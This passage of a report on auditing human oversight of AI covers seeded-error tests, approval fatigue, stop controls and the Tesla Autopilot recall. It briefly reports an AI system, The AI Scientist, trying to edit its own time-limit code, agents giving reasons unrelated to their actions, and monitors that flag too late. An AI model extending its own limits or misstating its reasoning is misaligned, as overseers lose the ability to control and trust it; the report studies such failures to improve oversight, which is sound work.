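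A correction can also come too late. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. If an officer at the lender notices an error the morning after the refusal letter has gone out, the auditor should count it as a miss.

### Few officers and repeated cases

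The figure of 93 assumes that each decision is independent of the others, as if 93 different officers each reviewed a different error. But decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of seeded files per officer, and ρ measures how alike one officer's decisions are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical results). With 20 officers and a ρ of 0.1, the auditor needs about 160 seeded files, or eight per officer.

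With only six officers, no number of files can support a claim that also covers future recruits. Even with thousands of files, the estimate would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. A claim about those six officers alone largely avoids this problem.

Repeated cases create the same difficulty. Showing officers 93 versions of one misread payslip would measure little beyond how well they catch that error. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use. Under this method, several runs of the same case do not count as separate cases. If cases fall into natural groups, such as several from one patient or customer, the analysis has to treat each group as a unit.

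### Airport screening

Airports have used planted errors for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a fictional gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the airport records whether the screener reports it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the technique to measure how often its officers spot weapons. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as a precedent for testing people who review AI. They also cite a rule that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not.

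According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020), the projected images also improve screeners' vigilance and attention, so the airport measures only how well screeners perform when they regularly see fictional weapons. If the lender seeded errors for a month and then stopped, its officers might catch fewer errors afterwards than the test suggested. If it seeded errors all year, the seeding would become part of the control, and the auditor could report the higher catch rate as long as the lender continued.

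Projection tests only whether a screener recognises an image, whereas government inspectors' covert tests cover the whole checkpoint. The official results are secret, but some have reached the press. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA officers in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96%. In 2017 it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round.

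The testers knew the procedures and were trying to defeat them, so their 70 attempts show how a checkpoint copes with a skilled opponent. If the attempts had been a random sample of everything that dangerous passengers might try, the true catch rate would almost certainly be below 12%. A misread payslip is an accident, so the lender's auditor should choose typical errors rather than the most deceptive ones. An auditor of a system that people have reason to attack, such as a filter for fraudulent claims, would want both kinds.

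### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images of overlapping objects, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

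The effect also appears in skilled work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer and missed 12% of the cancers.

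An auditor who tested the radiologists only in the special session would have seriously underestimated how many cancers they missed at work. The lender's auditor could make the same mistake by adding all 93 seeded errors in one week. The officers see about 200 recommendations a week, of which ten are wrong, so this would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 35%. Spreading the seeded errors over a year would raise it to less than 6%.

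Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large the distortion could be. Suppose the officers' sensitivity stayed at 2.05 but they adjusted their criterion fully to an error rate of 35%. Their catch rate would rise from 40% to about 81% with no improvement in skill, and their false override rate would rise from 1% to about 12%. An auditor who measured both rates would notice the change, but one who counted only the errors caught would wrongly credit the lender with better oversight.

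Some AI reviewers also check less when told that errors are less common. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model searching for wrong figures in financial drafts looked up more of the original figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. This only parallels the human effect, but it matters to an organisation that uses a second AI to check the first.

Reviewers who know about a test may catch more errors than usual, even if the test is well spaced. Pistillo and colleagues think seeded tests plausibly overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Projected images also make screeners more alert, so the auditor would do well to compare the seeded result with a re-review of some ordinary files. If officers caught 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones, either the planted errors were too easy or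 the officers recognised them.

### Confident people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software. They asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks with it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

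The participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an auditor had asked them whether they had reviewed the code properly, they would have sincerely said yes.

Almost all of them had done some checking. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the participants got on each of the 71 tasks:

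| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects in other ways. In five cases, they had the evidence in front of them but did not realise what it meant. A log showing that the lender's officers opened the payslip is far from enough to establish what the last row describes.

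Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code, so a long review may partly result from finding an error rather than lead to it. Participants who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable indicators.

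The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a test with only the easier defects would have made the same people look much better. The overall rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Part of the improvement may have come from practice, but the remark shows how a test can make reviewers more suspicious than they would otherwise be.

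An obvious fault seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The group with the intervening task had only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The tasks were short, and two-thirds of them contained some kind of fault, so the prevalence effect would probably make results worse in ordinary work. But some participants said they had made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The 39% figure is therefore no substitute for measuring the lender's officers, even though it happens to be close to theirs.

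### How much review a target requires

Many organisations have a person review only some of an AI's outputs, often those in which the AI is least confident. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, examined how much review this would require. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated how confident it was. Answers below a certain confidence level would go to a clinician.

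The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

R = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

Each system's confidence level was chosen using half the cases, then tested unchanged on the other half. To pass, a system needed the lower end of its 95% confidence bound to reach the 76% target. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases going to review, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

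Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the first half of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, about a third more than the 29.6% Sonnet 5 had to send. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

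No clinicians took part in this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer in 90% of the cases sent to it. They state this assumption and also calculate the lowest review success rate at which each system would still pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. These minimums are more useful than the assumed 90% because an auditor can test whether reviewers reach them.

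The success rate of review differs from the catch rate because some of the answers sent for review are already right. Suppose the reviewers performed like the lender's officers, catching 40% of wrong answers and changing 1% of correct ones. If the two systems were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, review would leave roughly 67% of Sonnet 5's reviewed answers correct and 78% of GPT-5.4's. Both systems would fall just short of the target. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed 90%, and an organisation that relied on that figure without measuring its own reviewers could be wrong about whether its system met the target.

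### Cases with no agreed right answer

All these calculations depend on someone judging which outputs are wrong. The lender's rules are enough to decide most applications, but competent officers may disagree about a self-employed applicant whose income varies. Suppose that 400 of the 9,500 recommendations counted as correct in the example were open to dispute, and that officers overrode 40 of them. If the auditor counted all 400 as errors, the catch rate would fall from 40% to 240/900, or 27%, even though the officers had done nothing differently. The false override rate would also fall, to 60/9,100, or 0.7%, and the lender would now meet that part of its claim.

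Such a change can be very large. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes that three AI systems wrote from recordings of consultations. The share of notes flagged as having a problem rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. A catch rate means little without a description of that standard, and nobody can compare it with another organisation's.

The auditor can have several people decide each doubtful file independently and count a recommendation as wrong only if they all agree. The report should state how many files this excluded, because an AI may make its most damaging mistakes in those files. The auditor may also be able to treat uncertainty as an answer. In one in five of the medical cases that Chatrath and colleagues used, the correct response was that the record lacked the necessary data or that the matter was medically ambiguous. At the lender, the right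 response to a doubtful file might be to ask for another six months of accounts, and the auditor could test whether officers do so.

Unfairness is harder to measure because people may disagree about the standard, as they did over COMPAS. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection can still apply if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once. An auditor can measure how well officers detect breaches of the lender's chosen definition, but this does not establish whether the lender chose a good one.

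### Planting errors in live work

Spain's AI agency would keep deliberate errors out of live work, because one that nobody catches could cost a real person a loan. Hunter and colleagues would allow them where the investigator can stop the drill before it does serious harm. They accept that a drill in a separate test environment is safer but may not show how people behave in their normal work. They would never allow live drills in some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons. In a hospital, a manager might time drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors might have the power to suspend them.

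In the lender's case, using invented applicants removes most of the danger. The auditor can place their files in the ordinary queue and have the software block any letter or payment, so nobody loses a loan if an officer misses the error. Real applicants still wait a little longer, because reviewing 93 extra files takes about 15 hours. The lender must also remove the invented files from its statistics and from any data it uses to train the AI. Altering the AI's recommendations for real applicants would be harder to defend, because if the block failed, it would harm someone who never agreed to take part.

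Hunter and colleagues compare their drills for officers to the fake scam emails that companies send to see whether staff will click on them. They warn that some officers may become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment, or may start using AI tools that the organisation does not monitor, while others may overcorrect and reject good advice. They recommend watching for these effects and explaining the purpose of each drill to participants afterwards. If someone fails, the first response should be mild, such as a warning, followed by training if the problem continues.

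Even a warning may be unfair if it rests on a few files. An officer who normally catches 40% of errors has an 8% chance of missing all five in a test. Among 20 such officers, one or two would probably do so by chance. It would be better for the lender to tell its officers that some files are invented, without saying which, and to use the results to judge the control instead of the individuals. Officers who fear for their jobs have a reason to hunt for the planted files or override anything doubtful, so the auditor would no longer be measuring how they normally review files.

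## What can be verified about warnings, approval prompts and stop controls

Suppose a test shows that the lender's officers catch only 40% of wrong recommendations, and the lender responds by adding a yellow banner that reads "Check the income figure", meant to appear whenever the AI had trouble reading a payslip. An auditor can inspect the design and code to establish that the banner exists and what triggers it. The auditor can also search the logs and replay old applications through a copy of the software to find out which files it appears on. To learn whether the banner helps officers catch errors, the auditor needs a trial in which officers work with and without it.

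Auditors should still start with inspection and replay, which need few resources and can show that a measure has little chance of working. Suppose a replay of last year's 10,000 recommendations shows the banner on 350 of the 500 wrong ones and 3,800 of the 9,500 correct ones. Only 8% of the files with a banner contain an error, compared with 5% of all files, so officers would soon learn to ignore it. If the banner appeared on only 350 correct files, half of the files with a banner would contain an error, and a trial would be worthwhile.

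The table applies the same checks to the main operator-facing interventions. The last column describes a version of each one that could pass inspection and replay without helping anyone.

| Intervention | What inspection can prove | What logs and replay can prove | What only a trial can prove | A useless version that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | What triggers it and where it appears | Whether it appeared on the right files | Whether officers catch more errors because of it | A banner that officers have stopped noticing |
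| Confidence display | How the software calculates the figure | Whether files marked 90% are right 90% of the time | Whether officers look harder at doubtful files | "95%" on every file |
| Explanation | Which facts the software can cite | Whether changing a cited fact changes the recommendation | Whether officers recognise a bad reason | A sound rule applied to a misread payslip |
| Approval prompt | That nothing happens without approval | Who approved what, and how quickly | Whether people refuse harmful requests | A prompt so frequent that people approve by reflex |
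| Judgement before the AI's answer | That the screen hides the answer | Whether the officer entered a judgement first | Whether final decisions improve | An officer who enters "decline" every time |
| Training | What the course and test cover | Who attended and passed | Whether trained officers catch unfamiliar errors | A quiz on the definition of automation bias |
| Workload limit | The cap in the software | How many files each officer handled | How the catch rate changes with workload | A cap that nobody ever reaches |
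| Second reviewer | That two accounts must sign | Whether two people signed, and in what order | How many missed errors the second person catches | A colleague who countersigns everything |
| Override | Who can use it and what it changes | Whether the new decision took effect | Whether officers use it when they should | A working button that officers are afraid to use |
| Stop control | What stops and what keeps running | How long the system took to stop | Whether people notice the problem in time | A working button and no sign of when to press it |

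### Confidence displays and explanations

The lender's AI is right 19 times out of 20, so a label reading "95%" on every file would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give officers no reason to examine one file more closely than another. An auditor therefore has to check whether wrong recommendations receive lower confidence figures than correct ones. In the medical-records experiment by Chatrath and colleagues, the difference between these figures explained why one AI system needed much less human review than another that was almost as accurate.

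Explanations are harder to judge. Suppose the AI writes, "Declined because monthly income is below £1,500." The auditor can raise the income in a test copy and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation is false. If it does, the explanation is accurate but may still mislead the officer, because the AI could have misread a higher income on the payslip. The officer might feel less need to open the payslip because the rule is sensible and the applicant appears to fail it.

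In an experiment published in 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews more recent research on generative AI with similar results, in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers treated an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Agents can also give reasons that don't reflect what drove their actions. A trial of explanations should therefore include wrong outputs with persuasive reasons. If every output were correct, officers could do well by believing whatever they read.

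### Independent judgement, training, workload and second reviewers

People tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. One way to reduce this is to show the officer the AI's recommendation only after they have made their own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that chose its screen by asking staff which one they liked could easily choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

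Hiding the AI's recommendation from the lender's officers would achieve nothing, because they review only applications the AI recommended declining. For hiding it to work, the lender would have to mix in applications the AI recommended approving, which means more work. Having officers enter the payslip income before they see the AI's figure would still work, because the recommendation does not tell them the income. The log would then show whether an officer typed the same income for everyone, but not whether a wrong figure came from careless reading or an honest mistake.

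An auditor can verify attendance and test scores from training records. To find out whether the course improves reviews, the auditor could compare officers who have taken it with officers still waiting for a place. Both groups should be tested some weeks after the course, including on kinds of error it didn't cover. Otherwise a good result may show only that officers remember the classroom examples.

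A workload limit is easy to check but may control the wrong thing. If the lender caps officers at 40 files a day but also has them answer the telephone, they can stay within the cap on days when they have only an hour for reviews. A trial could randomly assign officers 20 files on some days and 40 on others, then compare the share of errors they catch. The lender might find that the cap should be lower, or that workload hardly matters because officers miss errors that their screen doesn't show.

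A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If each independently catches 40% of wrong recommendations, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still catch only 40%. An auditor can't tell from two signatures in the log which case applies. Two officers who use the same screen and have taken the same course are likely to miss the same errors, and a second officer who can see the first one's decision has a reason to agree with it. Independent reviewers would also roughly double the false override rate, to about 2%, if either could override the AI alone.

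### Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent may edit files, run commands, send messages and take dozens of other actions in an hour. Many agents ask the user for permission before the riskier ones. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because ChatGPT would ask before consequential actions and users could interrupt it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses the announcement as an example of how companies make the user responsible for safety.

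An auditor would have to split the promise that the user stays in control into smaller claims. Inspection can establish that the stop button exists and that the software blocks certain actions until someone approves them. Replay can establish whether the agent asks before every consequential action, provided somebody has defined "consequential". The auditor should also check that the software carries out exactly the action the user saw, and that approvals made automatically under an "always allow" setting are not logged as human decisions. Whether the user is in control depends on whether people refuse the requests they should refuse.

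Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Like the lender's 97%, the figure could mean that most requests were harmless or that users weren't paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which repeated prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users have to check each step, remember the agent's plan and anticipate side effects while doing their own work. The position paper draws on earlier research to explain why fatigue is likely, but it does not measure how many bad requests people approve.

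In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have grown complacent, or they may have learned to watch the agent's work and step in when something looks wrong. Watching and stepping in could be safer than approving everything, but an auditor who counted only approvals would record it as a loss of oversight.

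One response is to ask less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely, had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. An auditor can inspect and attack the sandbox to check whether it contains the agent. To test whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, an auditor could have the agent, in a copy of the system, occasionally ask to do something harmful, such as delete a folder unrelated to the task. The auditor should count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, for the same reason that the lender's auditor counts false overrides.

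### Override and stop controls

Overrides differ in how much power they give the operator. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) sorts interventions by how much thought they demand. At the simplest level, a loan officer could reject the AI's recommendation. At the second, the officer could change the decision, and at the third, correct an income figure the AI misread and have it assess the application again. An officer who can only reject has to do the whole assessment by hand, which is a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation.

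Herrmann also wants people to be able to start, end and reverse an intervention easily, and to see clearly when the automated process has resumed. An auditor can test all of this without studying anyone's judgement. The auditor might press the lender's stop button at five minutes to midnight with 30 applications in progress. If a separate program still sends the refusal letters at midnight, the button has stopped the AI without preventing harm to the applicants. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop in a "safe state", and this drill would show whether the lender's button achieves that.

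With an AI agent, the auditor also has to check whether the agent can undo the stop. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs its own experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Inspecting the system's permissions should have revealed this weakness, because the system was allowed to change the file that set its time limit.

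The operator's part in stopping an agent takes longer to test than the software's. Operators can't make good use of a pause button if they can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. The auditor can introduce a fault into a test copy of the system at an unannounced time and record when the fault begins, when the operator notices it, when they press stop and when the agent's last action ends. If the operator takes twenty minutes to notice the fault and the software then halts in one second, making the software halt faster would barely shorten the delay.

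### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. Tesla used warnings and attention checks to keep drivers engaged. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated whether these were good enough.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. It would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Among 135 incidents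 with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. An auditor who checked only whether the attention system worked as designed could have passed it. NHTSA concluded that the warnings did not adequately keep drivers' attention on the road, and that Tesla was an outlier among its competitors in combining a weak check on drivers with such a capable system.

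The driver could override Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel firmly enough, but Autopilot could then continue to control the speed. In 55 of the crashes that investigators analysed in detail, the driver seemed to have cancelled the steering without meaning to or realising it. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. The override worked, but the drivers apparently did not know which parts of the system were still running.

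On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V838 for 2,031,220 cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With the one-pull setting, an accidental steering override would also switch off the cruise control. The car would check attention more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways, and just after Autopilot came on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. The update also made the warning text larger in the Model 3 and Model Y and moved it higher on the screen.

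According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars had received the remedy by the end of 2025, almost 99% of the total. This is excellent evidence that the remedy was installed, but a car could count as remedied without using one of the remedy's five parts, the single-pull setting. On cars updated after sale, that setting was off by default, and drivers who switched it on could switch it off again, even while driving.

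On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another, recall query RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons, including 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental steering override. The document records no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

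The twenty crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA had investigated, but they are not enough to tell whether it reduced them. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types in the year or so to August 2023, about 17 a month. Twenty in just over four months is a much lower rate, but the comparison is unreliable because many cars did not have the update at the start of that period, NHTSA's count was preliminary, and Tesla does not learn of every crash. Its cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and an airbag goes off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla had also released separate updates aimed at some of the same problems, so even a real fall might not be due to the recall.

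NHTSA's own test gave clearer evidence about one part of the system. Its engineers covered the driver-facing camera and compared cars with and without the update. They found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began, and they did not need to recruit ordinary drivers to check this. The test did not show whether the update helped when the camera had a clear view, or whether drivers noticed the larger text sooner.

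NHTSA then sent Tesla 17 numbered requests for data that could settle the matter, with penalties of up to $27,168 a day for each failure to answer. For every part of the remedy, Tesla had to explain how that part addressed the defect, how the company had validated it with human factors methods, including tests on people, and whether the company had predicted a percentage reduction in crashes. NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of warnings and suspensions, the number of cars with the single-pull setting active, and the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update. For each crash, it asked for the time between the last warning and the impact.

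The mileage figures would let the regulator calculate crash rates instead of counting crashes, but comparing cars with and without the update could still mislead. About 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024, and the owners of the rest may have driven less or in places with poor reception. For a fairer comparison, Tesla would have had to send the update to cars in a random order. Tesla need not have withheld the safety fix to do this, which would be hard to justify, because an update for two million cars takes time to distribute anyway.

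Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy". Tesla's evidence on that point is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024) records that on 1 July 2024 the company requested confidentiality for its entire first response. Tesla later received an extension to 28 August for the question about its use of human factors science (NHTSA, 2024).

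NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query. When it began a separate investigation of Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), in October 2025, CBT News still described Autopilot as under investigation. The newer investigations also concern what drivers can do with a warning. In the October investigation, NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough time to respond to unexpected manoeuvres, such as a move into an oncoming lane. In another, opened in March, NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver soon enough. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further deaths but noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records.

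### Changing the interface over three months

A company's reviewers can also tell an auditor why a measure fails. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on mistakes they expected the AI to make, which required understanding its weaknesses.

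Faas, Dargasz and colleagues then followed a real oversight job for three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). Eight university tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. For the last weeks of the course, they made six changes to the interface.

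The tutors had found the work repetitive and felt cut off from the students and from one another. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the job more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference. They had some reason for doubt, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and the team used it to update the assistant only once.

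The study examined the tutors' experience of the work, not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. A more interesting job may keep reviewers attentive, but a filter could also lead them to choose entertaining conversations and skip the ones with errors. The study could not have separated these effects anyway, because it had eight tutors and no comparison group, and all the changes arrived near the end of term. Its most useful finding for an auditor is that a better screen could not make up for the missing link between the tutors' feedback and the assistant's behaviour. If the lender's officers never hear whether their overrides were right, a new banner is unlikely to solve that problem.

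### Testing effect by comparison

Suppose the lender redesigns its approval screen and says the catch rate has risen from 40% to 55%. A comparison with last year would be weak evidence that the redesign caused the rise, because the AI, the applicants and the staff may all have changed. The auditor needs officers to be randomly assigned to the old or new screen over the same period.

The number of wrong recommendations that each group has to review is:

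n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the screens are equally good. The figure 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For the lender:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.15² ≈ 170

The trial therefore needs about 340 wrong recommendations in all. A trial with only 50 per group would miss a real improvement of this size about two times in three, and the lender might discard a good screen. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 45%, would take about 1,530 wrong recommendations per group.

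The design effect makes this target unreachable if each of the lender's 20 officers uses only one screen. With ten officers in each group and a ρ of 0.1, a group's results provide no more information than 100 independent decisions would, however many files the group reviews.

A better design has every officer use both screens, in random order, so that most of the difference between individuals cancels out. If each of the 20 officers reviews nine seeded errors on each screen, the lender has 180 per screen, which is roughly enough unless the new screen helps some officers far more than others. Spread over a year, the 360 extra errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 8%. The auditor should keep that share the same for both screens, since officers catch more errors when errors are common.

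Having officers use both screens is a problem if they learn something from the new one. An officer who has spent a month entering incomes from payslips may keep checking them after returning to the old screen. To avoid this, everyone could start on the old screen and switch permanently on randomly chosen dates. This resembles the random order that Tesla could have used for its update, and nobody has to give up an improvement. The lender would need more errors or more time, because there would be few officers to compare in the early and late months.

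The auditor should choose the main measure before the trial and ask what other trials the lender has run. If a lender tested 20 useless banners, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seemed to help. Publishing only that trial would make a chance result look like evidence that the banner works.

The trial should also measure false overrides. If their rate rose from 1% to 3% while the catch rate rose to 55%, officers would correct 275 wrong recommendations a year instead of 200, but they would also wrongly change 285 correct ones instead of about 100. Their ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones (d′) would be almost unchanged, at 2.01 compared with 2.05, so the new screen would only have made them more willing to object. Detecting that rise in false overrides takes about 765 correct recommendations per group, which the ordinary queue can supply.

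The choice of comparison also affects what the auditor can conclude. If officers do better with a yellow banner than without one, the interruption alone may have made them pay attention. To test this, the lender could add a third version in which the banner appears as often but on files chosen at random. If the random banner helps as much as the real one, the code that detects bad scans is adding nothing, and the lender could replace it with a reminder.

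Finally, a warning may work at first because it is new. A two-week trial would capture the period when officers are most likely to read it, but the lender's claim covers a whole year. The auditor could keep seeding a few errors after the trial and compare the early months with the later ones. If a gain of 15 percentage points in the first month falls to three by the sixth, the report should not give 15 points as the screen's effect.

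## Why joint behaviour is hard to check

A wrong recommendation costs an applicant a loan only if the officer lets it through. The rate at which this happens is:

harm rate = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

The lender's AI is wrong in 5% of its recommendations to decline, and its officers miss 60% of those errors. The harm rate is therefore 3%, or 300 people a year. Testing the AI and the officers separately could lead the lender to a much lower estimate. Suppose the officers got 10% wrong when they decided the same kind of file without a recommendation. Multiplying 10% by the AI's 5% gives 0.5%, or 50 wrongful refusals a year, which is a sixth of the actual number.

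Multiplying the AI's error rate by the officers' error rate works only if officers do no worse on the files the AI gets wrong than on other files, and if seeing the AI's answer does not affect them. A benchmark of the AI measures the first rate, and a test of officers working alone measures their error rate across all files, but neither test checks these conditions. The calculation needs the officers' error rate when the AI's recommendation is wrong, which can be measured only when officers have such a recommendation in front of them.

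Real data show a similar gap. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Someone who knew only that the AI was wrong 30% of the time, and that inexperienced radiologists erred 20% of the time when it was right, would expect both to be wrong on 6% of the 40 mammograms, but both were wrong on 24%.

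That experiment used a simulated AI that was wrong far more often than the lender's, so its figures would not apply to a loan office, but they do show how inaccurate the multiplication can be.

### Files that are hard for both

An officer and an AI can both get the same application wrong even if neither sees the other's answer, because some applications are hard for both. Suppose one application in ten has badly scanned documents. The figures below are illustrative and assume that, within each row, the officer's errors are independent of the AI's.

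| Files | Share of all files | AI wrong | Officer alone wrong | Both wrong, as a share of all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Bad scans | 10% | 41% | 55% | 2.25% |
| All files | 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

The bottom row has the same error rates as before, 5% and 10%, but both are wrong on 2.3% of files instead of 0.5%. In general:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(officer wrong) + covariance

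The covariance measures how much the two error rates rise and fall together across file types. Here it is 1.8 percentage points, almost all of it from the bad scans.

Software engineers once had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson found the teams' mistakes were correlated, and that a model by Eckhardt and Lee attributes this to inputs that are hard for everyone. The paper argues that a person and an AI may still share fewer weaknesses than two AI systems do. Small image changes that reliably fool AI classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and even then much less. A loan officer might therefore be a better check on the AI than a second AI, but all three would have difficulty with a payslip that the scanner had cut in half.

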